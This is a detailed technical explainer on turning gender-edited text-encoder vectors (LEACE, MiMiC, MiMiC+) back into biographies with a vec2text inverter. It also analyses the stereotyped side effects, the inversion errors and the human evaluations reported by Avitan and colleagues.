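# Natural language counterfactuals through representation surgery: the method of Avitan, Cotterell, Goldberg and Ravfogel

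## The problem and the method in outline

A string counterfactual is a rewritten version of a text that shows the effect of editing the numbers a language model computes from that text. Researchers make such edits to change a model's behavior without changing the text or retraining the model. For example, they may want a program that sorts job candidates to ignore gender, or a chatbot to answer in a different tone. The edit is arithmetic on a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell from the edited list how the text's meaning has changed. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, convert the edited numbers back into sentences, which a person can compare with the original.

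An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called the text's representation. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so other programs can use the vectors instead of the texts. For example, a search engine can compare two vectors, and a classifier can predict a person's profession from one. A concept is a property of a text that a person can name. In all the experiments here, the concept is the gender of the person a biography describes, with two values, male and female. Avitan and colleagues assume that every text has exactly one value, an assumption they themselves call simplistic.

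The numbers in a representation are not labelled with what they encode. The encoder in these experiments computes a vector of several hundred numbers for each word and averages them into one vector for the whole biography. Gender is spread over many positions in that vector, and each of those positions also helps to encode other things. The published version illustrates the method with a toy representation of four numbers, (−30, 7, 22, 16), for the biography of a woman with a law degree. An intervention turns it into (13, −1, −9, 32). All four numbers change, and a reader can calculate by how much, but cannot tell from the differences whether the pronoun changed, or the university, or both.

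One remedy is to make the vector's numbers readable. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) describes a common approach that breaks a dense vector into features a person can interpret. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) belongs to a line of work in which the vector's positions correspond to questions about the text. Avitan and colleagues instead translate the edit into natural language, without making the vector itself readable. Their method suits someone who already has an encoder and an editing technique and wants to know what the two do together.

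The editing techniques are collectively called representation surgery. Each is a representation intervention, a function that edits a representation to change one concept and little else. Erasure removes the information about a concept from the representations. Steering moves a representation from one class of a concept towards another, for instance from the region of biographies of men towards the region of biographies of women. Steering also has many uses unrelated to gender. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists earlier work on style, persona and the refusal of requests, and itself uses a simple variant that adds a vector, scaled by a strength setting, to the model's internal state during text generation.

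### Three steps and one lawyer

The whole method fits in one formula:

s′ = enc⁻¹(f(enc(s)))

The method computes the string counterfactual, s′, as enc⁻¹(f(enc(s))). The encoder, enc, turns the original text, s, into a vector representation, and the intervention, f, changes that representation. The inverter, enc⁻¹, is a trained model that writes a text whose representation is close to a given vector. From the edited vector, it writes s′. The superscript normally denotes an exact inverse, but the inverter only approximates one, so even from an unedited vector it often writes a text that differs a little from the original. Avitan and colleagues use this text, the reconstruction, as their control.

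Their opening example is a two-sentence biography of a lawyer named Barry Wax. It mentions that he represents clients on a variety of legal issues, that Super Lawyers selected him for 2017–2018, and that he may practise before the courts in Florida. They apply three interventions to the biography's representation. LEACE is an erasure method. MiMiC is a steering method, used here to move the representation from male to female, and MiMiC+ moves it further in that direction.

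| Text | The lawyer | Year | Legal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Barry Wax, "he" | 2017–2018 | A variety of issues |
| After LEACE | Barry Wax, "his" | 2018 | A variety of practice areas |
| After MiMiC | Ms. Wax, "she" | 2016 | Labor and employment, real estate, bankruptcy, family law |
| After MiMiC+ | Ms. Barry, "she" | 2016 | Family law, with child custody, spousal care and legal malpractice |

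After LEACE, the biography still describes a man. LEACE erases gender only in the sense that a linear classifier can no longer find it in the vectors. The inverter still has to produce English sentences about a person, which usually need a pronoun.

Both steering methods turn the lawyer into a woman, as intended, but they also add unrequested details. The original names no field of law. The MiMiC version lists four, with family law last, and the MiMiC+ version makes family law her entire practice. The MiMiC+ version also uses the first name as a surname and lists legal malpractice twice, under a heading where it does not belong. Avitan and colleagues mark additions like these in their figure as stereotypical or otherwise undesired.

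Other changes probably have little to do with gender. All three outputs open with a year, include a phrase about the lawyer's practice and omit the sentence about the Florida courts. These changes appear after both erasure and steering, so the inverter is the likelier cause. The inverter also writes only short texts. An earlier version of the paper, *Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024), prints two more words of the MiMiC output, "Barris is", before the text breaks off, and these may be the start of the missing sentence. Family law appears only after steering towards female, which suggests that the edit introduced it. But one biography is not enough to establish the cause, and the figure does not include a reconstruction of this one, which would show what the inverter writes about Wax with no edit.

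### What "counterfactual" means here

In this setting, a counterfactual of a text is the same text changed only as much as needed to give the concept its other value. If the concept is gender, the counterfactual of a man's biography is the most similar biography that describes a woman.

"As little as possible" can mean different things. The simplest way to produce such a text is to swap the gendered words, as De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) did in *Bias in Bios*, a study of classifiers that guess a person's occupation from a biography. They removed first names, exchanged "he" for "she" and so on, and kept everything else. As they point out, the swap shows what a classifier would predict if the biography had used the other gender's words, not what it would predict if the person were of the other gender, because a woman with the same career might have described it differently. Showing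 the latter would require changing everything else that goes along with gender too.

Writing such fuller counterfactuals by hand is slow, and in 2020 programs could not write them reliably. *CausaLM* (2020) therefore edited the representation instead of the text. It assumes that comparing the original representation with the edited one is a good approximation of comparing the original text with a properly rewritten one. This avoids generating text, but with no text to read, a researcher has to trust that the edited vector corresponds to the rewritten text they had in mind. Avitan and colleagues start with the edited vector and generate the missing text from it.

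The first version of their paper, *What Changed?* (February 2024), lays out the assumptions as a causal chain:

Z → T → enc(T) → Ẑ

Z is the concept, here the gender of the person the biography describes. It influences the text T through pronouns and names, but also through what the biography mentions and how. The encoder computes the representation enc(T) from the text, and Ẑ is the concept as the representation encodes it. A word swap changes T directly, while a representation intervention changes enc(T) to try to change Ẑ. The inverter then goes from the changed vector back to a text that fits it.

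The output is a minimal edit of the original only if the intervention changes nothing but the concept and the inverter is accurate. In the toy example, the original biography describes a woman with a first degree from Emory University and a law degree from the University of Houston. The string counterfactual has male pronouns, but it also swaps the two universities. The intervention may have disturbed the information about education, or the inverter may have decoded it incorrectly, and it is impossible to tell which from the text alone. Reconstructions from unedited vectors help, because any kind of change that also appears in them must come from the inverter. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that this does not completely separate the two causes. An inverter that is accurate on ordinary vectors may do worse on edited ones, which need not resemble the vector of any real text.

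The condition on the intervention is also problematic because it assumes that gender can be separated from other properties inside the representation. Suppose the encoder places biographies of women close to biographies of family lawyers. An edit that moves a vector towards the women's biographies then also moves it towards family law. This is a failure by the standard of a minimal edit, but for someone who wants to know what the edit does, it is a finding that was not visible in the numbers. Texts used for inspection should therefore reflect the edit faithfully, including its side effects, whereas counterfactuals used as training data should have few side effects.

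### The biographies

The experiments need texts with a known value of the concept, and Avitan and colleagues take them from BiasBios, a dataset built by De-Arteaga and colleagues. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched sixteen snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from 2014 to 2018. They looked for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation, and found 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. The first sentence of each biography supplies the occupation label, and they withhold that sentence from the classifier. The gender label comes from pronouns, which makes it binary, and De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a binary label erases people who do not fit it.

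The dataset suits the question partly because its texts are short. Their median length is 72 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the inverter handles 64, so most of a typical biography fits. Nearly every text has explicit signs of gender, which makes it easy to see whether an intervention worked. The profession label allows a test of the second use, since classifiers trained on these biographies recognise some professions less often in women and others less often in men. BiasBios is also well known. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) calls it a widely used benchmark and uses its biographies as prompts for an image generator.

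The most important feature of BiasBios for this method is that its biographies reveal gender through much more than pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr", and trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, where random guessing would be right half the time, a classifier based on word lists reached 65.5% accuracy and a neural network 68.2%. Words like "women", "husband" and "mother" were the strongest predictors, but so many others correlate with gender that deleting them all would not be feasible. Editing the representation requires only examples of each class, not a list of words to swap, so it can in principle change signs of gender that nobody has thought to list.

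Gender and profession are correlated in these biographies, which also makes the results harder to interpret. For example, women make up only 14.6% of the surgeons in the test portion. An intervention that learns the difference between men and women from such data can pick up differences between their jobs too.

### One paper, five titles

Avitan and colleagues posted five versions between 17 February 2024 and 11 February 2025, and changed the title each time.

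| Date | Title |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | *What Changed?* |
| May 2024 | *Converting Representational Counterfactuals to Natural Language* |
| May 2024 | *Natural Language Counterfactuals through Representation Surgery* |
| October 2024 | *Intervention Lens* |
| February 2025 | *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* |

Avitan and colleagues published the paper under the last title in the Findings of NAACL 2025, a volume of papers from a computational linguistics conference in Albuquerque. They also renamed the method, from "intervention lens" in October 2024 to "counterfactual lens" in the published version.

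The versions differ in more than names. Avitan and colleagues retrained the inverter and reran the experiments between the May and October 2024 versions, so a number quoted from one of the first three versions may not match the published one. The October version and the published version report the same results for fluency, human judgements and classifier bias.

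## How the vector is edited and turned back into text

LEACE, MiMiC and MiMiC+ are short formulas that use the averages and spreads of the two classes' vectors. Turning an edited vector back into a sentence is harder because it takes two trained language models and many rounds of guessing.

### Erasing gender with LEACE

A linear classifier scores a text by a weighted sum of the numbers in its vector. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean vector. The "if" part holds because, for any convex loss (a penalty that grows at least in proportion to the error), a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss on that class's mean vector. If all classes share one mean, the classifier can therefore do no better than give every text the same score.

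So it is enough to make the two means coincide. Replacing every vector with zeros would do that too, but it would destroy everything else. Belrose and colleagues therefore look for the function that equalizes the means with the smallest average squared change, among functions that multiply the vector by a matrix and add a constant:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here x is the vector and μ the mean of all vectors. W is a whitening matrix: it rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. P keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, W⁺ reverses the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from x. With two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

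r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the class means. The fraction is a single number, so LEACE moves every vector along the line that joins the means, and only the distance varies from text to text.

LEACE removes a part of the vector with rank |C| − 1, where |C| is the number of classes. The published version of the paper mistakenly gives this as the rank of the projection matrix that LEACE multiplies the vector by before adding a constant. With two classes, that would put all the edited vectors on a single line and leave the inverter almost no information. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech classes from a model's vectors, the rank fell by 17. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives a matching count for a binary concept, with at most one direction removed. The vectors in the counterfactual experiments have 768 numbers, so up to 767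 dimensions survive.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If the two classes had the same mean on some coordinate but different spreads, LEACE could leave that difference. The inverter is a nonlinear network, so it may still recover some information about gender from an erased vector. This is one possible reason Barry Wax remained a man after erasure.

### Steering with MiMiC and MiMiC+

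LEACE changes the vectors of both classes. Steering changes only the source class, so the user must know which class a text belongs to. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, show that if only the means have to match, the smallest possible edit adds the same vector to every source text: the target mean minus the source mean. MiMiC, short for "Minimally Modified Counterfactuals", also matches the covariance, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together:

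f(x) = μₜ + A(x − μₛ)

A = Σₛ^(−1/2) (Σₛ^(1/2) Σₜ Σₛ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σₛ^(−1/2)

The subscripts s and t stand for source and target. If the vectors in both classes are normally distributed, the edited vectors have exactly the target's distribution, and no other function achieves this with a smaller average squared change. The vectors of real biographies may not be normally distributed, in which case only the means and covariances are guaranteed to match. The formula also requires invertible covariance matrices, and Avitan and colleagues set a regularization term of 10⁻⁵, presumably for this reason.

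MiMiC+ takes MiMiC's output and pushes it further in the same direction:

f⁺(x) = f(x) + α(μₜ − μₛ)

The strength α is 2 in all the experiments.

### The edits on a single coordinate

Suppose that gender affects only one coordinate, that this coordinate is uncorrelated with the others, and that the two classes are equally large. On that coordinate, the source class has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the target class has mean −1 and standard deviation 2. The table shows what happens to a source text with a value of 3 and to the average source text, which has a value of 2.

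| Edit | Text at 3 | Average source text |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean shift only | 0 | −1 |
| MiMiC | 1 | −1 |
| MiMiC+, α = 2 | −5 | −7 |
| MiMiC+ as printed in 2025 | 7 | 5 |

LEACE moves every text, from either class, to the overall mean of 0.5. MiMiC preserves a text's position relative to its class mean, so it moves a text at 3, one standard deviation above the source mean, to 1, one standard deviation above the target mean. MiMiC+ then adds twice the difference between the target and source means, 2 × (−1 − 2) = −6, which moves the text to −5.

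In the second column, MiMiC+ moves the average source text to −7, three standard deviations below the target mean. If the target class is normally distributed, only about one in 740 of its texts lie that far below the mean. MiMiC+ therefore produces vectors more extreme than almost any real example of the target class, and the exaggerated biography of "Ms. Barry" is consistent with this.

The last row comes from a sign error. The published version defines the direction as the source mean minus the target mean, and describes the push as a move towards the source mean. Such a push would undo the steering and overshoot on the source side. The first version, *What Changed?*, correctly defines the direction as the target mean minus the source mean. MiMiC+ rewrote Barry Wax as a woman, so the error is probably in the write-up, not the code.

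### From vector to sentence

The inverter is a version of vec2text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, built to study a privacy risk. Companies often store vectors in outside databases on the assumption that nobody can read them. Morris and colleagues asked whether someone who obtained a vector, and could run the encoder, could recover the text. Trying every possible text is infeasible, so vec2text searches in steps:

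1. A language model writes a first guess from the target vector alone.
2. The encoder computes the vector of this guess.
3. Subtracting the guess's vector from the target gives a difference vector, which indicates how the guess is off.
4. A second language model, the corrector, receives the target vector, the guess's vector, the difference vector and the words of the guess, and writes a better guess.
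5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the guess's vector is close enough or the computing budget runs out.

A language model takes in a sequence of word vectors, not one long vector for a whole text. Small networks therefore convert each of the three vectors into 16 word-like vectors, which go in front of the words of the guess. Morris and colleagues train the corrector once, on first guesses paired with the true texts, and then apply it repeatedly. (The 2025 description of string counterfactuals reads as if each round involved more training, but in vec2text the rounds take place when the trained model is used.)

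Beam search makes the procedure more reliable. With a beam of 4, the program generates four corrections of each of its four candidate texts, then keeps the four of these sixteen whose vectors are closest to the target.

To produce a string counterfactual, the inverter takes the edited vector as its target. It does not receive the original text, so every name, date and place in the output must come from the vector or from what the inverter has learned about biographies in general.

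### How much the inverter recovers

Morris and colleagues reported that vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages word for word from the embeddings of GTR-base, an encoder built for text search. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with the same trained models.

| Procedure | Exact matches, 2023 | Exact matches, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
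| First guess only | 0% | 0% |
| 20 corrections | 40.2% | 58.2% |
| 50 corrections | 40.6% | 59.1% |
| 50 corrections and beam search | 92.0% | 94.0% |

The headline figure therefore depends on beam search and holds only for short texts. With an OpenAI encoder, Morris and colleagues exactly recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens, but only 8.0% of texts of about 81 tokens. Seputis and colleagues found that an inverter works best on texts close in length to those it was trained on. A model trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered 4.8% of the 32-token texts.

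Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained new inverters for three encoders and tested them on texts of 60 to 80 characters. They recovered 11.1% of general instructions and 14.8% of health-related ones for GTR-base, and 24.5% and 47.4% for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. These rates are far below the 92% reported in 2023, but they do not contradict it, because Elaasar and Lopes used less computation, with only five corrections and no beam search, and trained on different data.

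Newer inverters mostly aim to work with less access or on protected vectors. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two of them. ALGEN (Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a text generator for one encoder on public data, then uses a small number of vectors from another encoder to learn a linear map into the first encoder's space. Zero2Text (Kim and colleagues, 2026) needs no inverter training. An existing language model proposes sentences, and the program keeps those whose vectors best match the one being inverted. Either method could make string counterfactuals easier to produce for someone whose encoder has no inverter.

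*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) deals with vectors that have random noise added as protection, and cleans them before decoding. For counterfactuals, this cleaning might bring an edited vector closer to those of real texts, but it might also remove part of the edit.

### The settings for the biographies

Avitan and colleagues also use GTR-base as their encoder and average the word vectors from its last layer. They trained the 64-token first-guess model for 30 passes over Natural Questions, a dataset of Wikipedia passages, and then for 20 passes over BiasBios. Training on BiasBios teaches the model the style of web biographies, and possibly their stereotypes. They decode with 20 correction steps and a beam size of 4.

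The published version gives two different accounts of the corrector. According to the appendix, Avitan and colleagues trained it on BiasBios for 10 passes. The section on classifiers instead mentions the ready-made Natural Questions corrector of Morris and colleagues. That sentence also appears in the first version, so it may be left over from before Avitan and colleagues retrained the inverter. Anyone repeating the work needs to know which corrector was used, because Morris and colleagues trained their GTR-base models on 32-token texts, half the length Avitan and colleagues used.

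### Where the inversion can go wrong

Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that the inverter changes numbers, places and wording even without an edit. They print sample reconstructions next to the string counterfactuals, and some of the differences are hard to attribute to gender. In one pair, the reconstruction places Metropolitan State College in "DeKalb, MN", while the text after LEACE places it in Denver, Colorado. A college of that name did exist in Denver, so the mistake is probably in the reconstruction. Someone who compared only these two texts could wrongly conclude that erasing gender changed the location. In another pair, the two versions of a doctor's ten-digit registration number share little more than the first digit.

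Recovered text can contain such errors even when its vector closely matches the target. In Morris and colleagues' test on 81-token texts, the vectors of the recovered texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to the targets (1 means the same direction), but only 8% of the texts were recovered exactly. Evidently, many different texts have nearly the same vector, and details like digits barely change it.

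Another difficulty is that an edited vector may correspond to no text. There are only finitely many texts of up to 64 tokens, so they account for almost none of the continuous space of possible vectors. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove a similar result for language models that generate text: when someone steers such a model by adding a vector to its internal state, the probability that any prompt produces the same state is zero. This holds for random steering vectors and for the usual kind, the difference between two class means. A vector chosen to match one prompt's state at one position would almost surely fail to match at the next. In experiments on three models, they tried to invert the steered states and to imitate them with long prompts full of examples, and found no match.

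The theorem does not cover an averaged encoder vector edited with MiMiC. The counting argument still applies, so an edited vector would exactly match a text's vector only by coincidence. But the inverter does not need an exact match, as long as some suitable text has a vector close enough to the edited one.

Inversion is likely to be less reliable when the distance is large. Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate, and the overlap between recovered and original texts fell to 13% of its previous level. An intervention moves the vector in a direction that separates real texts, rather than at random, but it can also take the vector away from anything in the inverter's training data. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models. Steering a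 model's state in a straight line from one weekday towards another made its answers jump between days that are not neighbors. When the steering followed the curved region that natural states occupy, the answers went through the days in order.

When no text matches the edited vector exactly, the inverter writes one whose vector is near it. To match a strong push towards "female", it may add details typical of women's biographies, because changing the pronouns alone does not move the vector far enough. This could explain why family law dominates the lawyer's biography under MiMiC+. Part of the problem can be measured by encoding the string counterfactual and computing its vector's distance from the edited one. The inverter makes this comparison at every step, but Avitan and colleagues do not report the results.

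### MUtE: erasure and counterfactuals as one operation

LEACE and MiMiC look like separate tools, one for removing a concept and one for switching it. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, derives both operations from a single function. The idea is to erase a concept by mapping each class onto the same shared distribution, with a separate reversible function for each class. To obtain a counterfactual, one applies the source class's function and then reverses the target class's function:

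x′ = fₜ⁻¹(fₛ(x))

A text and its counterfactual therefore share one erased vector. In the one-coordinate example with normal distributions, the erased value shows only that the text is one standard deviation above its class mean. Reversing the target's function places the text one standard deviation above the target mean, at 1, which matches MiMiC's result. LEACE can't be reversed this way because it sends every text to 0.5. MUtE and MiMiC differ when there are many coordinates and the data are less regular, because MUtE repeatedly rotates the space and reshapes each coordinate to align more than means and covariances.

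Saillenfest compared the methods on 628 biographies, each under 32 tokens long, encoded with GTR-base and decoded with vec2text. One measure was the share of pronouns and titles that matched the target gender. The other was BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how much word sequences overlap, computed against versions of the biographies with the gendered words swapped by rule.

| Source of the decoded vector | Gender words switched | BLEU |
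|---|---|---|
| Encoding of the word-swapped text | 98% | 78.7 |
| Mean shift | 46% | 61.0 |
| Linear optimal transport (MiMiC's formula) | 65% | 60.5 |
| MUtE | 85% | 32.9 |
| Linear approximation of MUtE | 92% | 31.2 |

In the first row, the inverter decodes the vector of a real text of the other gender, a control that reconstructions cannot provide. It gets nearly every pronoun right, so the missed pronouns under MiMiC's formula come mainly from the edited vectors and not from a general weakness of the inverter.

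Saillenfest argues that the linear methods score well on BLEU because they change too little. That explains some of the gap, but MUtE also damages details. In one sample, it turns a man with degrees from Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania and the University of South Carolina into a woman, but it also moves Mercyhurst to South Carolina and invents an "Eric University" in Pennsylvania. MiMiC keeps both institutions in the right states, but its text opens with "He received her BA". The linear approximation of MUtE switches more gender words than MUtE itself, so linearity does not explain why MiMiC switches too few. MiMiC makes the smallest change that matches the means and covariances, which may be too small to switch every pronoun.

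## What the texts reveal about an intervention

Avitan and colleagues decoded thousands of edited vectors and counted words in the resulting texts, because one lawyer's biography isn't enough to tell what an edit does in general. They used 7,578 biographies of men and 6,982 of women, all short enough for the inverter.

To keep the inverter's own errors out of the count, they compared the string counterfactuals with the reconstructions, not with the originals. Each word w gets a score:

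score(w) = log [ p(w | edited) / p(w | unedited) ]

Here p is the word's share of all the words in the string counterfactuals or in the reconstructions. A positive score means the word is more common after the edit. If the inverter doubles the frequency of "various" whether or not the vector was edited, both shares double and the score is zero. The inverter's errors cancel only if it makes them equally often on edited and unedited vectors.

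### Words that rise and fall

The published version lists 30 words for each edit and direction. These are some of them:

| Edit | More frequent | Less frequent |
|---|---|---|
| MiMiC, male to female | ms, she's, maternal, newborn, geriatric | himself, prof, enterprise, hardware |
| MiMiC, female to male | mr, him, developer, managers | she's, caring, classrooms, refugee |
| MiMiC+, male to female | ms, nurses, parenting, maternity | he, his, engineer, developer |
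| MiMiC+, female to male | he's, mr, developer, chairman | she, her, elementary, pregnancy |
| LEACE, men's biographies | ms, colleagues, grace, teach | elite, theater, mentor, hollywood |
| LEACE, women's biographies | him, mr, authority, adventure | compassion, babies, classrooms |

Titles and pronouns change as intended. Avitan and colleagues also find themes in the other words that change. After LEACE, for example, they see fewer words about care and education in the women's biographies, and more about action, authority and success. But the words that become more common also include "hunger", "eat", "hot", "failure" and "agricultural", which fit none of these themes.

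The score itself is partly to blame, because a ratio favors rare words. Suppose that both sets of texts contain 315,000 words, roughly what 7,000 short biographies would have:

| Word | Count in reconstructions | Count in counterfactuals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "he" | 600 | 9,000 | 15 |
| A rare word | 0 | 5 | 17 |

The ratios here are computed after adding 10⁻⁶ to each share, the smoothing constant that Avitan and colleagues use. They drop only words that occur fewer than five times, so a word with five occurrences can outrank a pronoun with thousands. This seems to happen in practice, since neither "he" nor "she" is in any of the published lists for MiMiC, although switching pronouns is its most visible effect.

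The lists also contain fragments like "kau", "0560" and "//", and ten-digit numbers such as 1215242727 that look like the registration numbers of American health workers. Each real registration number belongs to one person, so when the same number recurs in several texts, the inverter probably produced it because it could not recover the right digits.

The first version of the paper, from February 2024, used a score close to the plain difference in frequency, which favors common words. With that score, Avitan and colleagues reported that "of" and "the" ranked third and fourth among the words that gained most from a change to male, and connected this with research on how men write. They also reported gains for "medical", "university" and "member". None of these words is in the published lists.

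Words that recur despite such changes are better evidence. "Developer" becomes more common when MiMiC or MiMiC+ changes women's biographies into men's, and less common when MiMiC+ does the reverse. MiMiC produced both shifts in May 2024 too, with a differently trained inverter. "Nurses" becomes more common in male-to-female edits in both the 2024 and 2025 lists, though under MiMiC in one and MiMiC+ in the other. "Caring" becomes less common in MiMiC's female-to-male edits in both lists. The steering edits therefore seem to shift biographies between software and nursing as well as between men and women.

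### Professions that change with the pronoun

Word counts cannot show whether a single person's profession changed. For that, the published version prints twelve randomly chosen pairs of texts, including these:

| Edit | Reconstruction | String counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| MiMiC+, male to female | He is an MD | She is an RN, a registered nurse |
| MiMiC+, male to female | "Dr." Meka has a Ph.D. in global affairs | "Ms." Meka has the same Ph.D. and an interest in global medicine |
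| MiMiC, male to female | Dr. Ahn has a certificate from a board of pediatrics | Dr. Ahn has one from an academy of nurse practitioners |
| MiMiC, male to female | He studies data mining and information security | She studies e-health and patient satisfaction |
| MiMiC, female to male | Naomi has a master's degree in nursing | Naomi has a master's degree in cardiology |
| MiMiC+, female to male | She advises clients on information security | He advises clients on information security |

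All four sampled changes from male to female either introduce nursing, medicine or patients, or make an existing connection with medicine less senior. Avitan and colleagues note that "Dr." often becomes "Ms." in doctors' biographies. Meka's biography loses the title but still mentions the doctorate.

Naomi's biography is the most informative of the twelve. The edit was supposed to make her a man, but the text still says "her", and her nursing degree has become a degree in cardiology. A program that swaps gendered words could not produce this result. This result suggests that profession and gender are so entangled in the vector that an edit can change profession without changing gender. The last pair in the table shows that a clean edit is also possible, even with MiMiC+.

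### Which gender readers see

To test whether the edits worked, Avitan and colleagues hired five native English speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The annotators saw an original biography next to its string counterfactual, in random order, and gave the gender of the person in each. The results cover 100 judgements per condition:

| Edit | Seen as male, before and after | Seen as female, before and after | Unclear, after |
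|---|---|---|---|
| MiMiC, female to male | 3%, 82% | 97%, 17% | 1% |
| MiMiC, male to female | 90%, 9% | 10%, 86% | 5% |
| MiMiC+, female to male | 12%, 84% | 87%, 16% | 0% |
| MiMiC+, male to female | 91%, 9% | 9%, 88% | 3% |
| LEACE, women's biographies | 11%, 66% | 85%, 26% | 8% |
| LEACE, men's biographies | 92%, 64% | 5%, 32% | 4% |

The annotators' agreement on gender had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their answers matched the dataset's label for only 85% to 97% of the unedited originals, so MiMiC's 82% and 86% are not far below the best possible result. MiMiC+ adds only two percentage points in each direction, a small gain given the extra stereotypes it introduces.

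For LEACE, the published version compares each group before and after the edit and finds a significant change. Erasure is meant to make the two groups indistinguishable, so it is more relevant to compare women's biographies with men's after the edit. Annotators saw 66% of the women's and 64% of the men's as male. A chi-square test on all three answers gives a statistic of about 2.0 and a p-value of about 0.37, so there is no sign that the texts still reveal the original gender. With 100 judgements per group, the test could have missed a difference of ten points, but the difference before the edit was 81 points.

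This also helps to explain why the text still describes Barry Wax as a man after the intervention. If the inverter had recovered gender from the erased vectors, men's biographies should have come out male more often than women's, but they did not. More likely, the inverter has to produce some pronoun and usually produces a male one.

That preference may not come from LEACE. In the May 2024 version, three students judged texts from the earlier inverter. They rated 40% of LEACE's outputs as male for both groups, and 44% of the women's and 32% of the men's as female. They called the rest unclear, often because "he" and "she" occurred in the same text. LEACE's formula was the same in both versions, so the later preference for male probably comes from the retrained inverter or the different annotators.

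### Whether the edits damage the writing

Avitan and colleagues also asked the crowd workers which text of each pair was more readable and which was more grammatical. They conclude that most of the edits did not degrade quality. Their own counts for readability give a less favorable picture:

| Edit | Original better | Counterfactual better | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE, women's biographies | 55 | 16 | 29 |
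| LEACE, men's biographies | 52 | 28 | 20 |
| MiMiC, female to male | 71 | 21 | 8 |
| MiMiC, male to female | 41 | 44 | 15 |
| MiMiC+, female to male | 76 | 14 | 10 |
| MiMiC+, male to female | 41 | 46 | 13 |

Avitan et al. tested whether annotators preferred the original in more than half of all judgements, so an answer of "same" counts as evidence against a preference for the original. For LEACE on women's biographies, annotators preferred the original in 55 of 100 judgements, which is not significantly more than half (published p = 0.18). Without the ties, the count is 55 to 16, and the p-value is below 0.00001. The effect is even larger for grammar, where about half of the answers were ties. After MiMiC's change from female to male, annotators preferred the original's grammar by 37 to 6, yet the published p-value is 1.00.

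When ties are left out, annotators clearly find the original more readable in four of the six conditions, all except the two changes from male to female. The p-values assume independent answers, which may not hold if several annotators judged the same text. Agreement between annotators was also low, at 0.23 for readability and 0.21 for grammar.

A preference for the original does not show that the edit did the damage, because the inverter alone could make a text worse. The May 2024 version separates the two by comparing string counterfactuals with reconstructions:

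| Edit | Reconstruction better | Counterfactual better | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 15% | 7% | 77% |
| MiMiC | 18% | 9% | 73% |
| MiMiC+ | 30% | 8% | 62% |

Most pairs are ties, so LEACE and MiMiC add little damage beyond what the inverter causes. MiMiC+ adds somewhat more. Agreement was again low, at about 0.2, and the students were not native speakers.

The published version also reports perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text's words. Lower values mean more predictable text.

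| Texts | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 22.62 | 104.67 |
| Reconstructions | 18.17 | 52.58 |
| LEACE | 18.82 | 53.42 |
| MiMiC | 18.29 | 51.55 |
| MiMiC+ | 19.14 | 48.84 |

The edits barely change perplexity, which suggests that they add little damage. But the reconstructions have lower perplexity than the human originals, presumably because the inverter writes more generic sentences. Of the three edits, MiMiC+ has the highest perplexity under Mistral and the lowest under GPT-2. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a claim is true, since "RN" may be just as predictable as "MD".

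### Stereotypes from the inverter

When an MD in the original text becomes an RN in the counterfactual, the edit may have moved the vector towards nursing, or it may have changed only gender and the inverter introduced the change of job. Avitan and colleagues fine-tuned the inverter on BiasBios, in which most nurses are women, so "nurse" is a good guess when an edited vector clearly encodes a woman in health care but only vaguely encodes her job.

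Reconstructions cannot rule this out. The unedited vector of a male doctor comes from a real text and fits "MD" well, so the inverter can reconstruct the text without guessing. It might guess only when the edit makes the vector unusual, and the effect of those guesses would then remain in the word scores.

Saillenfest's control comes closer to a test, although Saillenfest did not count stereotypes. The control swaps the gendered words in a biography and decodes the vector of the swapped text. Its outputs stayed much closer to the swapped text than MiMiC's outputs did, so the inverter does not rewrite a biography merely because its subject is now a woman.

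A more direct check would be to write two versions of the edited biography by hand that differ only in whether they say "MD" or "RN", and encode both. If the "RN" version is closer to the edited vector, the edit itself favors nursing. If the "MD" version is closer, the inverter failed to find a better match.

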